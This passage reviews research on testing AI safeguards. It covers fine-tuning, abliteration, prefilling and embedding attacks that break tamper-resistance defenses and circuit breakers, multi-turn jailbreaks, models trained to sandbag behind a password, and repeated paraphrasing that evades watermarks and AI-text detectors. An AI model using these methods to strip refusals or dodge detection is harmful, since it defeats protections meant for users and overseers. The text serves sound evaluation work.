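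The argument against anchoring is less exact. An anchoring defense makes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_h$ weak or misleading near the released weights, but it does not control the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_c$ in this way. Following both gradients moves the model away from the released weights, where Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defense loses its effect. In an experiment on a Qwen3-8B model protected by Vaccine, the harmful loss soon levelled off under the harm-only attack, while the combined attack reduced it further. This result fits their explanation, but it covers only one defense on one model.

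### Six defenses under the combined attack

Zloczower and colleagues attacked six of the fifteen defenses with the same combined loss, without tuning the attack to each one. They measured the share of unsafe prompts that drew a harmful response, from 0 to 1. The table shows the average rise in that share over three runs.

| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.200 | 0.307 | 0.416 |
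| CTRAP | 0.229 | 0.324 | 0.375 |
| VAA | 0.707 | 0.239 | 0.705 |
| Vaccine | 0.701 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| SDD | 0.705 | 0.691 | 0.693 |

Only one released model was available for SAM-unlearning, and its score rose by 0.738. For the other five defenses, the attacked models kept their abilities, with average performance on four ordinary benchmarks changing by between −0.018 and +0.065.

The results for SDD are strong and consistent, and so are most of those for VAA and Vaccine. The results for VAA on Qwen3-8B vary much more, with an average rise of 0.239 and a standard deviation of 0.285. Three runs with rises of about 0.04, 0.04 and 0.64 would produce roughly those figures. One success is enough for an attacker who can keep the best run, but the average is a poor guide to how reliably the attack works on that model.

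Booster and CTRAP have the smallest increases, but these are hard to interpret without the starting scores. A rise of 0.200 could mean that the defense still blocks most requests, or that the model was already answering many of them before the attack. The figure for SAM-unlearning may overstate how well the attack worked. That model's ordinary benchmark scores also rose sharply, so some of the increase in harmful answers may come from restoring its ability to write sensible answers.

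The main results also don't show how a harm-only attack performs on the same models, so they establish that the combined attack works but not how much of its success comes from the capability term. A second attack suggests that the term is not always necessary. It trains on $\mathcal{L}_h$ alone, starting with a very high learning rate to move the weights far from the released model and then dropping quickly to a normal one. Against SDD, it raised harmful responses by 0.639 to 0.709, but reduced capability somewhat more on Llama-3.1-8B.

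This is almost the opposite of the attack that worked on TAR, which succeeded by starting gently. An evaluator has to try both gentle and aggressive starts, since a safeguard that survives one can fail against the other.

Zloczower and colleagues conjecture from these results that if a released model still has a harmful capability and the defense only locks access to it, an adaptive attacker can unlock it. The evidence so far fits, including the return of knowledge after RMU. But they have not proved the conjecture, and they did not run their attack on RepNoise or TAR, although they expect it to work on both. The conjecture also sets no upper limit on the computing power an attacker might need. A lock that took as much computing power to open as training a new model would be good enough for most purposes. The alternative is to make sure the capability is absent, either by filtering the training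 data or by unlearning that removes it, but current unlearning methods have a poor record.

### A wider search for attacks

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including TAR and circuit breakers. They used nine attacks:

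- two that fine-tune on harmless data, which show what an ordinary user might do by accident;
- six that fine-tune on harmful data, some of it in other languages or disguised by a trigger or a change of style;
- one embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone.

For every pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, for about 7,500 runs in all. Among the runs where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the researchers kept the one with the most harmful answers. Without that limit, the search tended to badly damage some models. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

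StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, based on how specific and convincing they were as well as whether the model complied. Every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defenses reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so its larger size did not protect it.

TAR had the clearest benefit of the five added defenses, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest. Because the limit on lost ability was relative to each model's starting score, a successful attack on TAR could leave a model scoring about 0.16, which would be of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

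Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves on three models, using the settings from the original papers. Booster and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Ordinary fine-tuning attacks with well-chosen settings defeated Booster here, which helps settle the doubt about its small numbers in Zloczower and colleagues' results. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two.

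Some of the defenses did better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned Booster's settings against this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the tuned defense failed against a full-strength attack. Such a defense could still help a company that controls how customers fine-tune its model, but not once the weights are public.

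TamperBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, so it doesn't directly test TAR's main claim about hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues' results are better evidence for that claim.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

Most pretrained models already contain a good deal of information about harmful subjects, so an attacker may not need to train them further. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two methods that involve no training. Abliteration finds the average difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts, then edits the weights to remove that direction. It works because refusal in many models depends largely on one such direction. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a few words of agreement and lets the model continue.

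They applied both attacks to SEAM and to a version of TAR that protects refusals instead of suppressing knowledge. That version had shown only modest results in its original paper, where attacks succeeded about 64% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 73% for ordinary refusal training. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for abliteration, which was much stronger than prefilling.

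| Benchmark | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, abliteration | TAR, no attack | TAR, abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarize their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from TAR on a smaller model. TAR is also an exception to the starting figure, since it began at 29% on HarmBench.

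SEAM clearly fails this test. On AdvBench, one edit chosen in advance on separate prompts succeeded 84% of the time. The figures for TAR need more caution because they count a prompt as broken if any of 96 edits worked on it. With one edit chosen at random, the rate on BeaverTails was 5%, the same as with no attack. The paper's results for TAR are also inconsistent. The full search on HarmBench succeeded 33% of the time in one table and 77% in another, and abliteration on BeaverTails succeeded 26% of the time in one experiment and 83% in another. TAR probably resists abliteration better than SEAM, but it is hard to say by how much.

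In that last experiment, the group also tested ordinary fine-tuning attacks, which succeeded 76.6% of the time on the undefended model, 75.8% with RepNoise and 50.4% with TAR. The RepNoise result agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that RepNoise gives almost no protection.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same kind of weakness in three other open-weight models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Harmful answers increased substantially under malicious system prompts combined with prefilling, and under attacks that removed refusal from the models' representations. A safeguard built only to resist fine-tuning can remain vulnerable to these easier attacks.

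Kuo and colleagues added simulated abliteration to the defender's training. On a small Gemma model, this reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. They designed both the defense and the test, so we don't yet know whether the defense survives an attacker who knows about it.

### Claimed and tested resistance

Designers of such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but in independent tests the best methods last only several hundred steps, usually with serious damage to the model's general knowledge and fluency (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

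Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. Each training step processes a batch of examples, so one pass through 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes about 313 steps. RepNoise's claim of resistance to 10,000 examples could therefore mean resistance to a few hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports. The units do match for TAR, whose designers first claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and, after the re-evaluation, found consistent resistance for about 500.

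Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained models to stop giving false answers, under pressure from a user or a system prompt, to questions they could answer correctly. Ten steps of fine-tuning could restore most of the behaviour. Adding a TAR-style term that simulated 16 steps of attack made the change withstand the ten-step attack, but the models then made less use of legitimate instructions in their prompts, and each training step took ten times as much compute.

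Step counts are useful for comparing defenses, but they are a poor measure of how hard an attack would be. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they consider it unclear whether that would hinder an attacker.

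## Testing safeguards that act on internal representations

RMU scrambles a model's representations of harmful text to suppress knowledge, and RepNoise does so to resist fine-tuning. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, two methods from mid-2024, also work on representations, but they aim to keep a chat model from giving harmful answers however a user phrases the request. Ordinary refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so an attacker who gets past the first few words can often get the rest of it.

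### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on two sets of text. The first contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, so that the model processes each answer as if it had already failed to refuse. The second, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The loss is

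$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r) - h(x_r)\rVert$$

Here $x_s$ is a harmful text, $x_r$ is a retain-set text, and $h_0$ and $h$ are the representations in the original model and the one in training. The first term is the rerouting loss. The two models start out identical, so the cosine similarity is 1. Training lowers it until the new representation is perpendicular to the old one, after which this term cannot fall any further. The second term penalizes any change in the representations of retain-set texts. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its starting value while $c_r$ rises from zero to that same value. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one processor.

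Zou and colleagues had two reasons to expect their safeguard to protect against attacks they had never seen. First, they assumed that the model must pass through similar internal states to write a harmful answer, whichever prompt led to it, so blocking those states should block every such prompt. Second, a long answer takes many steps, and the safeguard has another chance to interrupt at each one.

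The assumption about similar states is the weak point, because the loss moves the model away from the representations it originally used for the training examples, but training doesn't search for other representations that could produce the same text. In the group's own tests, protection against a category of harm also depended heavily on how closely the training examples resembled it.

### The original results

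The table gives attack success rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target complies.

| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
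| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The adversarially trained model had been trained against GCG, and it resisted that attack better than circuit breakers did but did much worse against the others shown. Circuit breakers also had little effect on ordinary use. Scores on a ten-point conversation test fell by less than 0.1, and the refusal rate for harmless real-world requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3.

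These were better tests than a list of old prompts, because several of the attacks used the protected model's own gradients or representations. But they were general-purpose attacks that nobody had redesigned to get around rerouting.

The group also tried leaving the representations unchanged and training a small classifier on them, which stops the answer if it flags any token as harmful. On five of the tests, attacks against the better classifier succeeded an average of 14.3% of the time on Mistral and 6.8% on Llama-3, somewhat more often than against rerouting. The attackers in these tests did not know the classifier was there. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that attackers have since also evaded monitors that read representations.

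### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training does include a search for dangerous internal states. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts. The first, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt $x$ into representations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns those into an answer. The simulated attacker adds a vector $\delta$ in between:

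$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\ \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\ y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker looks for the change to the model's internal representations that makes a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ most likely, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the harmless answer $y$ despite that change. Mądry's method for image classifiers is similar, but it changes pixels instead of representations. In practice the group attacked four layers at once, each with its own limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change.

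On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full method lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 6.8% and of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. With refusal training alone, the attack success rates were 13.5% and 3.9%. The full method also included adversarial training on the input vectors, and no Llama-3 test removed only the latent part, so we can't tell how much that part contributed.

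As with Mądry's method, how well this training works depends heavily on how good the simulated attacks are. A reimplementation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 steps of gradient search for each attack, and a real attacker can run far more. None of the six attacks in Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak tests altered input vectors or representations, so those tests didn't cover the kind of attack the model had trained on. The researchers also found prompts by hand that got past the finished model, though they describe finding them as relatively difficult.

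Latent adversarial training also made unlearning harder to reverse, but models still regained most of the lost score. After repeated training on just two forget-set examples, models unlearned by ordinary methods regained 74.7% of it on average, compared with 59.9% for models that also had latent adversarial training.

### Three changes to the embedding attack

A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a vector. In an embedding attack, the attacker adds extra vectors to the request and uses gradients to adjust them until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The vectors need not correspond to any real word, and the version Zou and colleagues used put no limit on their size.

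Athalye and colleagues had listed failure by an unlimited attack as a warning sign in 2018, and 9.6% is a very low success rate for one. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious for this reason, although they allowed that findings from image classifiers might not carry over exactly. They made three changes to the attack:

1. The original attack was very sensitive to the learning rate. They kept the same rate but moved the vectors according to the sign of the gradient alone, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with pixels.
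2. The original attack started from a meaningless row of x's. Models would produce the agreeable opening and then carry on writing x's. Starting from an ordinary sentence solved this, and they kept the first sentence they tried.
3. They collected answers at regular intervals while the attack was running, up to 20 for each request, and counted the request as a success if the automatic judge accepted any of them.

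| Version of the attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 outputs per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes alone show that the original figures were far too low. They don't show that the safeguard was useless, because even the weaker original attack had succeeded 92.1% and 80.4% of the time on the unprotected models. The claim that the safeguard was completely broken depends on the third change.

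### Do 20 outputs inflate the result?

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes between the average success rate over several attempts and the share of requests on which any attempt succeeds. The second measure suits an attacker who can keep the best result, but it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) finds that reported success rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

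Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random outputs by hand and found one false positive, an output that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful. Suppose the judge makes this mistake on 5% of failed outputs, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success among 20 failed outputs is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

So a safeguard that blocked every single output could still appear to fail on nearly two-thirds of requests.

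That is a serious problem for the method, but it isn't large enough to explain the result. If the 51.7% on Llama-3 was genuine and the judge wrongly passed 64% of the remaining requests, the total would be about 83%. The judge would have to wrongly pass about 21% of failed outputs to make 99% of failed requests look like successes. At that rate, a check of 20 failed outputs would have only about a 6% chance of finding one mistake or none.

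The 64% figure is probably too high. The 20 outputs come from successive stages of one attack on one request, so they are likely to resemble each other. Mistakes would then cluster on certain requests, which would lower the share of requests affected.

The 5% is uncertain too. Schwinn and Geisler also checked 20 outputs that the judge had rejected, which suggests that it had accepted the first 20. If so, one in 20 is the share of accepted outputs that the judge should have rejected, but the calculation depends on the share of failed outputs that it accepts. The second share can be much smaller when attacks rarely succeed. For example, if the judge accepted only two of every 20 outputs, it would be wrongly accepting fewer than 1% of the failures.

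Schwinn and Geisler give two reasons for thinking that they did not overestimate the success rate. First, the request behind the one false positive had several other outputs that really had broken the model. One genuine success is enough because the success rate counts requests, but this covers only a single request. Second, three of the 20 rejected outputs were in fact successful attacks, so the judge seemed to miss successes more often than it reported false ones. By the same arithmetic as before, if 15% of rejected outputs are really successes, a request with 20 rejected outputs has a 96% chance of having at least one success among them. Many requests that the judge counted as broken because of a false positive would therefore also have had a genuine success.

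Both rates come from tiny samples, so the true figure could be a little under 100%, but these results are still very hard to reconcile with the original claim of 9.6%. Checking one accepted output by hand for every request would have settled whether the figure was 100%.

The new attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers. This supports Schwinn and Geisler's point that the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. But identical 100% success rates cannot show whether circuit breakers make the attack take longer or require more computation.

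### Attacks that use only text

Schwinn and Geisler largely accept the objection that the embedding attack matters only for open-weight models. The attack is a practical break for anyone relying on a downloadable model with circuit breakers, but for a company that keeps its weights private, it is a sanity check, which the safeguard failed.

A text-only attack followed in 2025. In their study of twelve defenses, Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write attack prompts by trial and error, and it succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers. The model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. Over 160 attempts, a judge with a 5% error rate would almost certainly produce a false success, so the researchers' hand check of the successful attacks matters a lot.

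Their attack needed more than the chatbot's replies, because its score combined the judge's rating with the probability that the protected model gave to a harmful target text. An interface that shows only finished answers would not reveal that probability. The attack therefore breaks circuit breakers when the attacker can see the model's probabilities, but there is some doubt about whether it would work without them.

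Nasr and colleagues treat circuit breakers as a case of training against known attacks, which fails against new ones. That description fits the adversarially trained Mistral model better, since Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful answers rather than attack prompts. A more likely explanation for their failure is that a model can produce harmful text through internal states that the training did not reroute, though the attack's success doesn't prove this.

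Attacks spread over several turns need even less access to the model. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and approaches its goal gradually. An automatic scorer counted 54.2% of the attempts against the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model as successes, compared with the 3.8% average in the original single-turn tests. The scorer was sometimes wrong, so the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm that they worked. The original claim covered only single-turn attacks, so this result doesn't contradict it, but most chatbot users send more than one message.

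### Where the safeguards did better

At least one later test was less one-sided. Hossain and colleagues included Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack in TamperBench and found that it increased harmfulness comparatively little in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The difference may arise partly because TamperBench grades how specific and convincing an answer is, while Schwinn and Geisler counted an attack on a request as successful if the judge accepted one output in 20. An attack that gets a model to comply with every request can therefore still score lower on TamperBench if the answers are mediocre.

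This did little for the overall security of circuit breakers, or of latent adversarial training, which TamperBench also covered, because an attacker who has the weights can choose to fine-tune the model.

The best evidence for rerouting comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained models to answer quiz questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. To recover the hidden ability without the password, they found a direction in the representations that separated honest answers from bad ones and set the model's position along it to the honest value. This closed 99% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores. When they added circuit breakers to the lock, the same edit recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly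 worse than before the edit. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%.

The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of the original level. Removing the circuit-breaker weights brought back the ordinary lock. Le and colleagues' explanation is that rerouting acts again each time the model processes a token, so it undoes an edit made earlier in the network.

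A second experiment shows how easily an evaluator could have missed this protection. The researchers applied the edit to a circuit-breaker model that another group had released. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they checked only which answer letter the model ranked highest. When the model generated free-form text, much of it was incoherent, and the edit recovered only 35% of the gap in usable form.

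All the edits that failed in the first experiment were fixed in advance and applied to every question. One was a set of trained input vectors, which recovered at most 2%. These were much like the vectors in an embedding attack, except that all the questions shared them. Schwinn and Geisler instead computed new vectors for each request. Le and colleagues accept that attacks like Schwinn and Geisler's break circuit breakers, and claim only that rerouting withstood the fixed edits they tried.

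## Testing text watermarks and AI-text detectors against paraphrase

RMU, TAR and circuit breakers are meant to limit what a model will write, whereas a text watermark is meant only to make the model's output recognizable afterwards. The attacker therefore works on the finished text and doesn't need the model's weights. Having another model reword the text is the most effective attack and also the most ordinary.

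### How a green-list watermark works

At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* changes the scores just before the model picks a token:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to get a number.
2. It uses that number to seed a random generator, which colours a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
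3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token from the new probabilities.

Adding $\delta$ multiplies the odds of a green token by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 when $\delta = 2$. If green tokens had 50% of the probability before, they now have 88%. If the model was 99% sure of a red token, as it might be of "Obama" after "Barack", the green share rises only from 1% to 7%. The watermark signal therefore comes mostly from places where the model has several plausible next words. Memorized passages, fixed formats and many lines of code carry very little of it.

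The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens $g$ among all $T$ tokens, and computes how many standard deviations the count lies above chance:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without the watermark would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A watermarked text with 140 green tokens scores $z = 40/7.1 = 5.7$. If a paraphrase leaves only 112 green tokens, the score drops to 1.7. A threshold of $z = 4$ requires 129 green tokens here and flags about three unwatermarked texts in 100,000. A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would flag about 4,500.

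The original paper's case for robustness rests on a similar calculation. In a version of the watermark that allows only green tokens, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens out of 1,000 can turn at most 400 of them red. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a score of 6.3. But the calculation assumes that the attacker edits only a fifth of the text, when a paraphraser can rewrite nearly all of it.

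The designers considered machine paraphrasing, but they assumed that any model without a watermark would be much weaker than the watermarked one. They reasoned that an attacker with an equally good model would use that model to write the text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) reply that an attacker may still want the watermarked model for the hard part, such as answering a specialized question, and then use a weaker one to reword the output.

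### The cost of a longer context

The green list can depend on more than one previous token. The number of tokens it depends on, $h$, is the watermark's context length, and choosing $h$ involves a compromise between secrecy and robustness.

With $h = 1$, an attacker can learn the green lists by counting which tokens tend to follow which. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times and estimated the lists for 181 common words. They then built a tool that suggests green words to a human writer. The detector nearly always ranked the resulting human texts as more heavily watermarked than the model's real output.

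A longer context makes the lists much harder to learn, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible contexts by the size of the vocabulary. But a token's colour then depends on $h+1$ tokens in a row, and changing any of them redraws the colour at random. If each token survives a rewrite with probability $s$, independently of the others, all $h+1$ survive with probability $s^{h+1}$. The table applies this to the text with 140 green tokens, assuming that 70% of its tokens survive.

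| Context length | Runs that survive | Green tokens expected | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 120 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 34% | 114 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 17% | 107 | 1.0 |

Real paraphrases often keep whole phrases, so more runs would survive than this calculation suggests, but it still ranks the context lengths correctly. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a green-list watermark with the same three context lengths. After paraphrasing, the shortest kept the most signal and the longest kept almost none.

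One way to soften the compromise is to use a keyed rule to pick one of several earlier tokens, and have that token alone determine the colour. Most edits to the context then leave the colour unchanged.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermarks text by choosing among sampled tokens, without adding anything to the logits. According to *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), the model samples several candidates for the next token, a function seeded with a secret key scores each one based on the token and its context, and the highest-scoring candidate wins a tournament. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the text.

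Suppose the key gives every token a random score of 0 or 1, and a tournament picks the higher-scoring of two candidates. An ordinary token scores 1 half of the time, but the winner of two different candidates scores 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives the watermark its signal. Averaged over all possible keys, both candidates are equally likely to win, so the model's overall word frequencies stay the same. A green list, by contrast, deliberately shifts probability towards one part of the vocabulary.

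SynthID-Text shares two weaknesses with green lists. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the candidates are all the same, so the tournament can't affect which token is chosen. And because the scores depend on context, rewording the text replaces them with new random ones.

### Detectors that use no watermark

A teacher or a website can't rely on watermarks, since the writer may have used a model without one. Other detectors look for traces that models leave unintentionally. Some are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. DetectGPT instead uses the probabilities of the model that may have written the text. It makes many slightly altered copies $\tilde{x}$ of a passage $x$ and computes

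$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \operatorname{mean}\big(\log p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Text that a model wrote tends to be near a local peak of that model's probability, so small changes make it less likely and $d(x)$ is large. Human text is less often near such a peak. A paraphrase by a different model moves the text away from the peak without changing its meaning.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphraser called DIPPER to test detectors. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from novels with more than one English translation, which gave them long paraphrases by skilled writers. The user sets how much DIPPER changes the vocabulary and how much it reorders the content. The group paraphrased each text once, without consulting any detector, so this was a fixed attack.

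The table gives the share of 300-token texts by GPT2-XL, a small 2019 model, that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | No paraphrase | Lightest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100.0% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

The paraphrases stayed close in meaning to the originals. At the strongest setting, 94% were closer to the original, by an automatic measure, than the two texts in an average pair of human paraphrases are to each other.

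The best-known result is the drop in DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% after paraphrasing, but the starting figure overstates how well the detector worked on text from larger models. Before any paraphrasing, it caught 14.3% of text from OPT-13B and essentially none from GPT-3.5 at the same false positive rate. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in July 2023 for low accuracy. For the larger models, then, paraphrasing mostly weakened detectors that were already failing. Of the four detectors, only the watermark worked well on unaltered text.

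### Searching a record of everything the model wrote

Krishna and colleagues proposed that the company running a model store every answer the model gives. To check a suspicious text, the company searches this database for the closest match and flags the text if the match is close enough. The search doesn't depend on style, and a paraphrase keeps the meaning and many of the important words, so it should still match its source.

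With 3,000 stored answers from GPT2-XL, a standard word-matching search caught 97.8% of the strongest paraphrases, compared with 55.8% for the watermark on the same task. Growing the database from one million to 15 million texts lowered detection from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for passages in the style of Wikipedia. A popular service can answer millions of queries a day, so its database would pass 15 million texts within days or weeks. The search also needs about 50 tokens to work well, and it can't cover open-weight models, whose users don't send their text to any company.

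Sadasivan and colleagues defeated the database search by running DIPPER repeatedly, using each paraphrase as the next input. The search still found almost every text after one round, but its accuracy was below about 60% after five, even though the database held only 1,000 machine-written texts. The rewriting did some damage to the content. Human raters gave 70% of the first-round paraphrases and 61% of the fifth-round ones one of the top two marks out of five for preserving it.

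The search can also implicate innocent people. Suppose a malicious teacher asks the company's model to paraphrase a student's essay. The paraphrase goes into the database, and the student's original now matches it. This worked every time in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests. It is hard to prevent because the defense accepts loose matches in order to catch paraphrases, and the student's essay is a loose match for the model's version.

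Repeated paraphrasing worked even better against the green-list watermark. On 300-token texts from OPT-13B, one round with DIPPER lowered detection from 99.8% to 80.7% at a 1% false positive rate, and five rounds lowered it to below 20%. An attacker who could query the detector and keep the least suspicious of the five versions lowered detection further, to 4.0% on text from a smaller model.

### A limit on detection

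Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on any detector that scores a text. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the distribution of machine text and $\mathcal{H}$ the distribution of human text. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Whatever threshold a detector uses, the texts it flags form a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If $x$ is the false positive rate, the true positive rate is at most $x + \text{TV}$, and it can't be more than 1. The AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in deletion audits, is the area under the curve of one rate against the other. It follows that

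$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + \text{TV},\,1)\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about how much it matters. Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people. They support this assumption with simulated data and estimates for GPT-2 models of different sizes, but nobody can measure TV precisely for real text. A watermark is designed to make the model's output differ from human writing, and it can bring TV close to 1, where the limit matters little. The limit becomes relevant again once a paraphraser without a watermark has rewritten the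 text.

Krishna and colleagues object that the theorem does not apply to their database search, because the search works equally well however human the text sounds. They are right about this, since the company's records contain information that the text alone does not. But repeated paraphrasing still weakened the search, for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

### Does more text restore detection?

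Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues gave the main reply to the theorem in 2023. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, explains that the distance between collections of $n$ machine texts and $n$ human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, so the limit on AUROC rises too.

Suppose a weak test flags 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones. This test is nearly useless on a single text. But suppose an account has posted 100 independent texts, all written by a person or all by a machine. A machine account would have about 60 flagged texts and a human account about 40, each with a standard deviation of about five. Classifying every account with more than 50 flagged texts as a machine would catch about 97% of machine accounts and misclassify fewer than 2% of human ones.

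This helps a platform looking for automated accounts more than a teacher with one essay. It also depends on how much signal each text carries, because the number of texts required grows with $1/\text{TV}^2$. If TV were 0.02 instead of 0.2, detection would require about 10,000 texts.

The same reasoning applies to the tokens of a single watermarked text. If a paraphrase leaves tokens a fraction $\varepsilon$ more likely to be green than chance, the detector should reach a score of $z$ after about

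$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

tokens. In the example with 112 green tokens out of 200, $\varepsilon$ is 0.12, so a threshold of 4 would require about 1,100 tokens of equally diluted text.

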